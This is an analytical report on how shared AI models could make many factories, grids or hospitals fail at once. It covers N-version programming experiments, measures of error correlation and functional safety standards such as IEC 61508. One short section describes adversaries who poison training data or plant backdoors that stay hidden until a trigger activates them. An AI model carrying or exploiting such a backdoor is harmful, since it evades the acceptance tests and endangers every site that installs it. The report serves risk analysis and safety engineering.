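Many of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. The researchers did not check the model's accuracy. But even a correct alert takes up a nurse's time, and the extra work reached many hospitals in the same weeks, when they had the least time to spare. Alerts generally increased at larger hospitals, while the change varied more among smaller ones.

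### Feedback through a grid or market

Separate sites can fail in the same way without affecting each other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls this common-mode failure and distinguishes it from propagation, in which disruption in one service contributes to failure in another. Many simultaneous failures are therefore not enough to establish propagation. Common-mode failure and propagation can also occur together, as they easily could on a power grid.

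Suppose 500 factories each have a two-megawatt battery and an AI scheduler that buys electricity when it is cheap. When the price drops at two in the morning, all 500 schedulers start charging within the same minute and add 1,000 megawatts of demand. That is about the output of a large power station. The virtual power plant in Suzhou, by comparison, cut demand by 30 megawatts. The price then jumps, so the schedulers all stop charging, which makes it fall again, and the cycle repeats. No component is broken and each scheduler is working as its owner intended, but the grid operator has to balance a load that keeps swinging by 1,000 megawatts.

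*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that correlated behaviour by AI agents is a new kind of risk because people act in concert only intentionally. This overstates the difference, since depositors can rush to a failing bank without agreeing to. Schedulers that use the same model would differ from depositors mainly by reacting faster and more uniformly. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* claims more narrowly that institutions whose models learned from similar data may move as a herd and amplify swings in a market already under stress.

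The synchronised response can also come from people. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* gives a hypothetical example in which one AI agent manages a grid after a power cut and another writes the public announcements. The first agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is fragile but no longer about to fail. The second takes this to mean that the substation has been repaired, and announces that residents can use power normally. Thousands of them switch on their appliances, and the substation goes down again.

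Failures on a power grid usually spread to other services. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) identify electricity and information technology as frequent hubs for this kind of escalation. This argument is based on how infrastructure is connected, and the battery example above is hypothetical. The closest test is still the experiment with language-model agents in financial markets, where there is no grid equipment to overload.

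### Attacks on a shared component

An attacker can cause a common failure deliberately. Sharma and Pursiainen describe adversaries who corrupt a model's training data or plant a backdoor, so that the model appears to work normally until a trigger activates it. If only one plant uses the model, the damage may stop there, but one successful intrusion into a base model or a popular industrial product could reach every site that installs it. Ordinary acceptance tests might miss the tampering, because the model performs well as long as the trigger is absent. Sharma and Pursiainen discuss the threat in general terms and give no example from a working plant or grid.

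The calculation with 1,000 sites assumes that the common trigger strikes at random, so it does not apply to attacks. An attacker can choose a day when reserves are already low. The possibility of an attack also makes accidents harder to diagnose. When Cloudflare's network failed in November 2025, its engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again as good and bad files alternated, and partly because a separately hosted status page happened to go down at the same time.

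Firms can become more exposed at the same time even if they share no components. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites Anthropic's release of its Mythos model as a case where new capabilities, without any flaw, changed the risks insurers face. If attackers gain a much better tool, every firm with weak defences is immediately in more danger.

### Why harm grows faster than the number of failures

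Separate sites usually rely on the same limited reserves. Suppose that ten repair crews serve the 1,000 sites and that each crew can restore one site a day. If 1,000 failures happen one at a time, each site loses a day of output, for a total of 1,000 lost site-days. If they all happen together, the crews restore ten sites a day, and the last ten are not restored until the hundredth day. The total is then 50,500 lost site-days, about fifty times as many. A supplier that can reverse a fault remotely would greatly shorten the queue, but some machines need repair on site, as many computers did after the CrowdStrike software outage of 2024.

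Hospital beds run out more abruptly. In a hypothetical group of five neighbouring hospitals, each has 100 beds, 85 of them full. If one hospital loses its systems and has to move 40 patients, the other four have 60 free beds and can take them all. If two hospitals each have to move 40, the remaining three have only 45 free beds for 80 patients, which leaves 35 without a bed. Because a single failure causes no shortage, the number of failures alone would not predict the harm from two.

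Grid operators share spare generation in much the same way. The grid of the eastern United States and Canada relies on mutual aid, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Gerri* (2024). At the height of a cold spell in January 2024, PJM exported power equal to nearly 10% of its own demand to its neighbours, whereas in 2014 it had imported power from them. The arrangement works as long as the neighbours do not all run short at the same time.

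In December 2022, several power stations failed at the same time, and Louisville Gas and Electric and Kentucky Utilities, which run a joint system, ordered rolling blackouts. They had never before cut off customers in response to an energy emergency. The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) listed the causes found by the official inquiry and by the companies' own. Some of the companies' generators had failed or could not reach full output. Imports also fell, and capacity from a regional sharing group became unavailable, because power stations in neighbouring areas had broken down just as demand there was rising.

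PJM's own reserves also fell short. Utility Dive reported that firms that arrange for customers to use less power had told PJM they could cut demand by 4,336 megawatts on 23 December, but they delivered 1,100. Cold weather and broken equipment caused most of these problems. Learned models were involved only in the low forecasts, which the Kentucky commission did not list among the causes. But a software fault that stopped the power stations would run down the reserves in the same way.

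Recovery can itself create a surge in demand. After Cloudflare restored its file, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the customer dashboard, causing a second disruption that lasted almost an hour.

### What the International AI Safety Report says

Bengio and colleagues write that a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, now support applications in health care, finance, education and other fields, affecting billions of people. A fault in one of these models can affect every application that depends on it, and so several sectors at once. The researchers add that apparently independent models may share vulnerabilities because they have come to process information in similar ways. They consider faults difficult to repair after deployment because repairs disrupt operations.

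These claims about shared models and shared weaknesses rest on seven cited works, none of which is an investigation of factories, grids or hospitals that failed together. The source for the size of the dependence is a publication about documenting the effects of foundation models. The sources for the spread of faults are a philosophical article on algorithmic decisions, a classification of systemic risks, and two works on what happens when many decision-makers use one algorithm or build on shared components. A research hypothesis and a survey are cited for the convergence of separate models.

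The two works on shared algorithms and components need particular care. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, reach their result on shared scoring rules without assuming any unexpected shock. But they model choices between alternatives, such as which applicants to hire, and kiln controllers do not compete with each other for the best option. *Picking on the Same Person* has mixed results, which only partly support the report's general statement.

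Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of correlated failures among AI agents in real use is still limited. The passage therefore helps explain why experts take the mechanism seriously, but it gives no basis for estimating how often such failures occur.

### What breaks the link

Local training can remove a shared fault if it changes the model deeply enough and the local data include the situation that triggers the fault. The kilns in the earlier example would have been safer if one round of training had included a power dip.

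Differences in how sites use a product can matter just as much. During the Cloudflare outage, customers on the older version of its traffic software got no error pages, but the model gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots turned away many real visitors, while the rest noticed no effect. A faulty kiln model would likewise do less harm if it only advised operators than if it controlled the kiln directly.

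Regional differences may have helped in the 2022 storm. New England's grid operator forecast peak demand accurately, though it had more trouble at other hours. A spokesman could not name a definite reason, but told S&P Global that the region depends less on electric heating and that its temperatures may have been closer to normal, which would have given the software more past data to work from.

Staggered updates are a strong protection against bad releases. If a supplier sends a faulty version to 100 of the 1,000 sites and waits a day, the other 900 can keep running. Cloudflare has since changed its systems to fall back on the last configuration known to work, where possible. However, staggering also delays urgent updates. Cloudflare had been sending its bot file everywhere within minutes because attackers change their tactics quickly, and a plant that delays a security fix for a week stays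 exposed for that week. Staggered updates also don't protect against storms or supplier outages, and a fault that appears only in rare conditions can pass through every stage unnoticed.

Even customers of the same provider do not necessarily depend on the same model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that providers maintain several families of models that fail in different ways. This helps a hospital only if its fallback model comes from a different family and runs on servers that are still working.

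*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against condemning shared algorithms based on a quick analogy with agriculture, where one disease can destroy a uniform crop. It questions whether using a single algorithm in hiring or lending makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere. Those doubts do not apply directly to machine stoppages, but the crop analogy does not prove that factories sharing an algorithm will fail together either, because their equipment, raw materials and staff differ.

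Variety can also reduce accuracy, because the alternative system may be worse. In December 2022, ERCOT had a backup forecasting system from General Electric. It could draw on only one provider's weather forecasts, and an ERCOT forecaster later said its errors were larger than those Itron's models would have produced.

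## How often do different models make the same mistake?

Shared ancestry and shared data can make models fail together, but only measurement can show how often they do. Software engineers faced the same question about human programmers in the 1980s. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. This method can be very reliable if the versions fail independently. For example, if each version fails once in 1,000 runs, a given pair would fail together once in a million.

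### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They could not discuss the task with one another, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million further tests. A version failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

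Six versions of the program never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. Yet two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such tests if the versions had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight versions failed together.

Programmers who had never spoken to each other made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give different results when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and these shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method might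 be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. They also warned that the result might not extend to other programs, and defenders of the method argued that stricter development practice would restore independence.

Programs can fail on the same inputs even when none was copied from another, as Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically in 1985. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies their model to AI systems that write and check software. In this model, some inputs are hard for every program. Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on half of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs. If these failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.01% of inputs. But they both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.5% of all inputs and fifty times as many.

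The fair baseline for claim (a), about many systems failing at once, is therefore how much thirty engineers' mistakes would overlap if each wrote a dryer controller separately.

### Counting errors instead of agreement

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are usually right. The made-up counts below show how this agreement can hide a large overlap in their mistakes. Each model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 100 wrong.

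| Outcome | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| Only one right | 180 | 80 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 7 | 24 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 3 | 36 |

The number of questions that both models get wrong rises from 10 in the first case to 60 in the second, although the share of questions to which they give the same answer rises only from 81% to 90%.

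Researchers measure this overlap in several ways. One is to divide the number of joint errors by the number expected if errors were independent, which gives 6 for the second column and about 10 for the students' programs. Another is the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both models fail on exactly the same questions. It is about 0.56 for the second column. A third is how often two models pick the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. In the second column this happens on 36 of 60 such questions, or 60%, compared with about a third if the models chose at random among three wrong options.

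The best measure depends on the use. If two dryers overheat and shut down on the same night, the country loses their output even if they failed in different ways, so the right measure is the number of joint failures. If one model checks another, an identical wrong answer is worse than two different ones because there is no disagreement to alert the operator.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to separate chance from correlation. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

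joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent models are both wrong on 0.5% of cases. If the worse model is also wrong on every case the better model gets wrong, both are wrong on 5% of cases. Two pairs of models with identical accuracy can therefore differ tenfold in how often they fail together.

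### Programs written by AI agents

Forty years after the student experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated it with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to five coding agents, systems that let a language model write, run and correct code. Using 23 models between them, the agents wrote 69 programs in three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and went on to the million-test trial.

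More than half of the 48 versions never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 tests, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. That ratio of 3.7 is misleadingly low compared with the students' ratio of 10, because a single very poor version, with 10,469 failures, accounts for roughly three quarters of the expected coincidences. Within each programming language, between 3 and 24 joint failures would be expected if failures were independent, and Ron and colleagues observed 419 in every case.

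Most of the overlap came from one geometry error. The task involves finding the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger when the points lie nearly in a line. Ron and colleagues could compare failures in 146 pairs of programs written in different programming languages, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same tests. Knight and Leveson's paper includes the specification, so the specification or other people's solutions may have been in some models' training data, which could make the overlap unusually high for this task.

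Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 to 131, and the worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. They consider this strong evidence that redundancy is worthwhile, and cutting average failures by two thirds is a real benefit. But voting removed only the faults peculiar to one program, not the fault that programs shared. A rough calculation from their failure rates suggests that the average would have fallen to about 0.3 if the programs had failed independently.

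*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test on 224 programming-contest problems, with twelve models and five languages. The researchers first discarded programs that failed basic checks. Average reliability, meaning the share of cases in which every test was passed, rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.91 for groups of five that voted. This was only 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. For groups of three, the figure was 43%.

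This comparison also comes closest to isolating the effect of a shared model. When all five programs came from the same model, voting captured only 24% of the available gain, compared with 44% for mixed groups. Asking the model to reason step by step or to be unconventional barely helped. Sharing a model therefore makes failures more alike, but most of the loss remains even when the models differ.

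Programs with different test results can also share a fault. On one puzzle about the layout of a grid, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but Nogueira and colleagues read the code and found that most of the programs relied on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignored the layout. A factory that compared two controllers only by their past alarms could miss a shared fault in the same way.

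The models' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary tests. Much of this difference may come from the scoring, because the overlap score that Nogueira and colleagues use grows with the number of tests, and each problem had about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests. A real difference would be worrying for safety, since protective functions have to work at the limits of normal operation.

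### Wrong answers to the same questions

The largest set of measurements comes from multiple-choice exams. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg) used the published answers of 349 models to about 12,000 questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on another, Helm. When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

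More accurate models agreed more often in their mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. On Helm, sharing a developer added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added more than 5. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 points, the same increase in accuracy added less than 2, and sharing an underlying design added nearly 8.

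Goel and colleagues studied the same subject at about the same time, using a more elaborate measure. It corrects for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and accounts for the probability each model gives to every option. *Correlated Errors* reports that they too found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Errors in the test cause some of these shared mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. All 37 gave the same wrong answer to one question, and 36 gave the same wrong answer to each of six others, but some of this agreement arose because the questions were flawed. A bad answer key inflates the apparent overlap most for accurate models, because they make fewer real mistakes. It could therefore explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement.

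*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and counted the questions that every model got wrong, since voting among the models cannot produce a correct answer to those. The corrected count is zero out of 330 mathematics questions. The paper reported 17 in June, but its project page, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), withdrew that finding in September after an audit. Sixteen of the 17 were grading defects, such as a reference answer of "864 inches²" that no model's response could match, and the last was an answer that had been cut short. There were also no competition-code questions that every model got wrong, and the only remaining case on any of the tests was one question, out of 124, that reviewers considered ambiguous.

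This is the best evidence against a blind spot common to all AI models, but it offers a factory little reassurance. Zero out of 330 is consistent with a true rate of nearly 1%, and a plant that compares only two or three models doesn't benefit from the other 64.

The study also notes that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often a whole group fails. This is a mathematical point, so it does not depend on the grading. Suppose three models answer four questions. Model A gets questions 1 and 2 wrong, and model B gets 1 and 3 wrong. If model C gets 1 and 4 wrong, all three fail on question 1. If model C gets 2 and 3 wrong instead, the three never all fail on the same question. In both cases, every pair shares exactly one error. A regulator who wants to know the chance of a thousand sites failing together therefore needs more than a table of pairwise correlations.

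### Do better models fail together more often?

The studies disagree about whether more capable models share more mistakes. In the programming contests, stronger models' mistakes overlapped less with those of other models. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that weak models make the same simple errors, such as using a method that is too slow for large inputs, and that the strongest models avoid them. The exam studies instead measure whether two wrong models choose the same option. A pair of models could be wrong together less often but choose the same option more often when both are wrong. Neither result shows how two industrial controllers would behave as they improve.

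Even if error correlation does rise with capability, better models can still make fewer errors together. By the formula above, two models that are each wrong on 20% of cases, with an error correlation of 0.2, are both wrong on 7.2% of cases. Two better models that are each wrong on 5% of cases, with a correlation of 0.5, are both wrong on 2.6%. An owner of two machines should therefore still prefer the better models, even though their joint errors are about ten times as frequent as they would be if the errors were independent, compared with less than twice as frequent for the weaker pair.

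Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open-weight models on true and false statements, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted hardly changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%. For someone choosing a second model, its error rate is more useful to know than its maker.

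The simulated-trading study, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, also finds that capability affects how similarly models behave more than provider does. Before building its markets, the study tested seven models in 64 trading scenarios. Sensible traders should all buy an underpriced share, so the researchers subtracted the behaviour explained by the gap between price and true value and compared what was left. More capable pairs were more alike, while sharing a provider made no detectable difference. Averaging across even a very large group of such models could remove only about half of the remaining variation.

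The researchers conclude that buying from more providers does not address the main source of correlation. The evidence for this is weak. The study's seven models form only 21 pairs, and judging by its list of models, only about three of those pairs shared a provider. A moderate effect of sharing a provider could easily be missed in so few pairs, and *Correlated Errors*, which covered hundreds of models, did find one. Similar behaviour is also not always harmful. When the simulated traders had accurate information, adding more of them kept prices closer to the true value.

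### From test questions to equipment

All of these experiments give every model the same input, but thirty milk dryers do not receive the same input at the same moment. One may be drying wet milk on Monday and another on Thursday, so a weakness common to all thirty could cause thirty separate stoppages over a year. The experiments test only for a common weakness. To stop together, the dryers would also need a common trigger, such as a heatwave or a faulty update.

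A controller's errors also differ from wrong exam answers because they vary in size and can be corrected. A controller can open a gas valve slightly too far, detect the rising temperature, and close the valve again before any harm occurs. Two controllers could therefore make correlated small errors for years without stopping a plant. But a delay of a few seconds, which wouldn't matter in an exam, could be serious in a furnace.

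Specialised industrial models may differ from one another more than chatbots do. Each learns from particular sensors, raw materials and machines, and some are small models not built on a general language model. But they could also overlap more, because a narrow industry may have only two or three suppliers, which may all train on records from the same manufacturer's equipment. The grid forecasts of December 2022 are closer to industrial practice than any of these tests, but they do not separate the effect of the models from the effect of the weather.

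The studies outside programming also don't test whether AI models share mistakes more often than the engineers, operators or conventional software they would replace. In programming, Ron and colleagues reused the students' specification, which allows a loose comparison between people and AI.

### An experiment with controllers

A decisive test would repeat Knight and Leveson's design with industrial controllers. Engineers would build a detailed simulator of one process, such as the milk dryer, and collect about thirty controllers of each of these kinds:

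- learned models that different suppliers adapted from one foundation model, using records from different plants;
- learned models built on different foundation models, also with records from different plants;
- learned models built on different foundation models, but all with the same records;
- conventional controllers with rules written by different engineers.

The set with common records is included because a gap in the data can cause errors in every model trained on it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* proves that when a rare case is absent from a common dataset, separately trained models can all fail on it. For example, if a power dip appears in one record out of 10,000 on average, a collection of 10,000 records has a 37% chance of containing none. Retraining on the same collection with a different random starting point would not supply the missing case.

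The engineers would test every controller under the same conditions, including unusual ones such as a drifting thermometer, a power dip or a very wet batch. They would define failure in advance, perhaps as air hot enough to set off the safety trip. They would count joint failures separately for each type of condition, so that a few hard conditions did not dominate the result. They would also record how many controllers failed at once and how often each pair failed together. If every controller failed in a case, they would inspect it in case the simulator was at fault.

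The most important comparison is between the controllers that share a foundation model and conventional controllers that are equally reliable individually. If those sharing a model failed together much more often, the result would directly support claim (a) and measure the size of the effect. If both kinds failed together about equally often, the difficulty of the conditions would be the more likely cause, and replacing rules with a common model would add little to the risk of joint failure. Time-stamped fault records from working plants would then show how often the triggers reach many sites on the same day.

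Very reliable equipment is the hardest to test. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argue that experiments cannot establish that failures are independent in software that must almost never fail. If two controllers each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, both will fail together about once in 100 million runs. Even if correlation made joint failures a hundred times more common, engineers would need several million runs to see a handful. A simulator can do that many runs, but it includes only the rare conditions its designers thought of.

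## What does functional safety practice require, and can learned models meet it?

The main international standard for functional safety is IEC 61508, which covers safety systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts. It first came out in 1998, and the 2010 edition is still in force (IEC, 2010). Separate standards adapt it for process plants, machinery, railways, nuclear power and other sectors. *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university course text (Lundteigen, 2026), explains that plant owners usually work from one of these sector standards, while companies that make safety controllers work from IEC 61508 itself.

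### From a hazard to a required reliability

Before anyone designs protection, a team of designers, operators and maintenance staff examines what could go wrong with the equipment and its ordinary controller. For the milk dryer, these are the tower, the burner and the software that sets the gas valve. The team often uses a method called a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). They take the plant piece by piece and combine a quantity, such as temperature or flow, with a guide word, such as "more", "less" or "none". For "more temperature" in the tower, they list possible causes, consequences and existing safeguards.

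For each serious event, the team estimates how often it would happen without further protection and compares this with how often the owner can tolerate it. In one of Lundteigen's examples, the pressure in a tank would exceed its design limit once in five years, and the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years. Protection therefore has to make the event 2,000 times rarer. A single safety function could do this if it failed no more than once in 2,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). Two independent safeguards could also do it together, for instance if one failed once in 100 demands and the other once in 20.

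A safety function is a defined response to a defined hazardous event, such as the trip that shuts off the dryer's gas. It usually needs a sensor, a controller that makes the decision and a device that acts. The team assigns each function a safety integrity level, which corresponds to a band of failure probabilities:

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
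| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column applies to functions that have to act less than once a year on average, like most emergency trips. The right-hand column applies to functions that act more often or continuously. Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, but many railway signalling functions meet it.

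### Random and systematic faults

A thermometer that fails because a wire corrodes has a *random* hardware fault. Nobody can predict when a particular wire will fail, but records from thousands of thermometers give a usable failure rate. A *systematic* fault has a definite cause, such as an engineer typing the wrong shut-off temperature into the specification. Every shut-off system built from that specification has the same fault, so adding an identical backup doesn't help. The fault remains until someone corrects its cause, such as the design or a procedure.

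For random faults, engineers calculate the probability of failure and check it against the band. Whatever the result, they must also meet a minimum level of redundancy, because optimistic failure rates can make an inadequate design appear to pass. The minimum is usually higher for devices that contain software, since nobody can be certain of having listed all the ways they might fail.

Systematic faults are much harder to express as a rate, so the standard mainly regulates how people work. Engineers write down what each function must do, divide the software into small modules, check each stage against the one before, and bring in independent reviewers. The requirements become stricter at higher levels. The safety manual for an ABB industrial controller even prohibits loops, a basic feature of programming, in safety functions written in its text-based language, because simple code is easier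 to verify.

### What a second channel is worth

The usual way to make a safety function more reliable is to duplicate it. Suppose the dryer's gas trip has two channels, each a complete set of thermometer, logic and valve, and either can shut off the gas. The *beta-factor model* estimates how much the second channel helps. It has three inputs:

- λ (lambda) is the rate at which one channel develops a dangerous fault that stays hidden until the next test. Here it is 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about once in 114 years.
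- T is the time between tests, after which technicians repair whatever they find. Here it is one year, or 8,760 hours.
- β (beta) is the share of these faults that hit both channels.

With a single channel, the probability that a hidden fault is present rises from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next. The average over the year is λT/2, or 4.4 × 10⁻³. With two channels, the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is approximately:

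PFD ≈ (1 − β)²(λT)²/3 + βλT/2

The first term covers two separate faults that happen to overlap. The second covers a single fault that disables both channels. It has the same form as the single-channel result because the second channel gives no protection against such a fault.

| Arrangement | PFD | About one failure in | SIL band |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 230 demands | 2 |
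| Two channels, β = 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 39,000 demands | 4 |
| Two channels, β = 0.1 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,200 demands | 3 |
| Two channels, β = 0.5 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 460 demands | 2 |

A second channel raises the calculated reliability by two bands if the channels never share a fault, by one band if a tenth of faults are shared (β = 0.1), and by none if half are shared. At β = 0.1, shared faults account for about 95% of the remaining failure probability, so a third channel of the same kind would reduce it only slightly, while halving β would nearly halve it. The calculated band is not enough to claim a SIL, because the trip must also meet the requirements on redundancy and systematic faults.

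The value of 0.5 is an illustration, not a measurement of learned models. Engineers typically use values up to about 0.1 for hardware, depending on how well the channels are separated and how much they differ. If two copies of one learned model receive the same readings, β is 1 for errors in the model itself, because both copies give the same wrong answer. Two different models would probably fall somewhere in between. However, β describes dangerous faults in working equipment, so it can't simply be replaced with error correlations from exam questions and programming tests, which describe wrong answers to test inputs.

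### Layers that must not share a cause

Engineers also multiply probabilities across protection layers, in a method called layer of protection analysis. Suppose that the dryer overheats once every ten years. An alarm sounds, but one time in ten it fails or the operator doesn't respond in time. A separate shutdown system then fails one time in a hundred. If the layers are independent, the accident frequency is:

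0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year, or one accident in 10,000 years

Now suppose one learned model controls the burner and also decides which alarms to show the operator. It underestimates the air temperature, overheats the dryer and suppresses the alarm because its temperature estimate is normal. The alarm no longer reduces the risk, so the accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year, or one accident in 1,000 years. The shutdown system is as reliable as before, and someone who inspected each layer separately might find nothing wrong. If the shutdown system also took its temperature from the model, the accident could happen once every ten years.

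Real plants have several causes of overheating. If the model caused half of the upsets and stuck valves caused the rest, the alarm would still work for the valves, and the plant would have about one accident in 1,800 years. A better controller could also make up for the lost alarm. If it reduced upsets from one in ten years to one in a hundred, the plant would be back to one accident in 10,000 years. But the owner would be relying on the model for the tenfold reduction in accidents that the alarm and a trained operator used to provide.

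Lundteigen describes a rule that deals with part of this problem. An ordinary control system can be credited with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, because its owner cannot claim that it is more reliable than the weakest SIL 1 function. If the control system caused the upset, it gets no credit. The same limits apply to a learned controller, however accurate it is. The rule works only if the team knows what the model is connected to. If someone connects the model to the alarm display two years later as a software improvement, the team needs to revisit the original hazard analysis. Functional safety standards require plants to assess changes to the safety system for this reason, but a manager may not realise that changing the alarm display counts as changing the safety system.

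### Why learned models fit badly

Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI in safety functions. Lundteigen names four properties that safety software should have under the standard and that are hard to achieve with AI: a correct specification, freedom from built-in design faults, simplicity, and predictable behaviour.

The lack of a complete specification causes many of the other difficulties. An engineer can write that the trip must close the valve within two seconds when either thermometer passes a limit, and then test every part of that sentence. A learned model has training data in place of most such statements. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report (TR 5469) from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, warns that a model will be wrong if its data leave out important cases. Further training on common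 conditions can make this worse by steering the model away from rare but real ones.

Protective measures inside a learned model are also hard to separate. In conventional software, engineers usually design a measure for each hazard and test each one on its own. In a learned model, adding training examples of power dips may also change the response to wet milk. ISO/IEC (2024) notes that mitigations in general can have such side effects. Testing only the power-dip response would miss this change.

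A trained model's failures are systematic, even when they look random. The model doesn't wear out, and in normal use it usually gives the same wrong answer to the same input. Its failure rate varies with how often the plant produces inputs that it gets wrong. A rate measured at one dairy therefore depends on that dairy's milk, sensors and weather, and may change when the owner replaces a thermometer, even if the model stays the same. The λ in the beta-factor model doesn't depend directly on what the trip is measuring.

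Testing might seem to offer a way round all this, since engineers can measure how often a model fails without understanding it. The difficulty is the number of tests. If the true probability of failure per demand is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent demands is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. Engineers who want to show with 95% confidence that the probability is below p therefore need about 3/p demands in a row without a failure:

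| Upper limit of band | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 (p = 0.1) | 30 |
| SIL 2 (p = 0.01) | 300 |
| SIL 3 (p = 0.001) | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 (p = 0.0001) | 30,000 |

A single failure raises the number of demands needed to demonstrate SIL 2 from about 300 to about 470. Thirty dryers, each needing its trip to act once a year, would take ten years to provide 300 demands. Closed-loop control is even harder to test because its limits are set per hour. Demonstrating even the least strict SIL 1 limit, 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, requires about 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years on one machine.

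These figures apply equally to conventional software, but its developers rarely rely on such tests alone, because they also have a specification and simple code that reviewers can read. That other evidence is weaker for a learned model, so developers have to rely more on the test results.

The tests must also resemble real operation. A million simulated hours with dry summer milk would reveal little about a wet batch in January. ISO/IEC advises testing low-probability events more often than they occur if their consequences are serious. This is sensible, but engineers then can't apply the 3/p rule directly to the combined results. They first have to weight the results for each condition by how often it occurs in the plant, and that frequency is hardest to estimate for the rarest conditions.

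IEC 61508 allows manufacturers to use records from working equipment as evidence. Lundteigen cites a suggestion from Exida, a certification company, that the records cover 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications. A thousand devices would take 3.4 years to accumulate those hours, and a software upgrade can invalidate the earlier records. If a supplier released a new model every three months and restarted the count each time, it would need about 14,000 devices to reach the total before the next release.

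Suppliers have an incentive to sell many identical copies of a product, because the more they sell, the faster they collect evidence of its safety. But each copy also adds a site that would fail if that evidence had missed a fault.

### How TR 5469 classifies AI

ISO/IEC's report offers an example of how to sort AI systems by what they do and by how well engineers can verify them. The first scale has six usage levels. The dryer examples are illustrations of each level:

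| Level | Role of the AI | Example at the dryer |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automatic decisions possible | A model decides when to shut off the gas |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model checks the trip's thermometer for signs of wear |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety function that can decide automatically | An AI tool helps to write the trip's logic |
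| B2 | Used only to develop a function that cannot decide automatically | An AI tool helps to write a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model controls the burner, which changes how often the trip must act |
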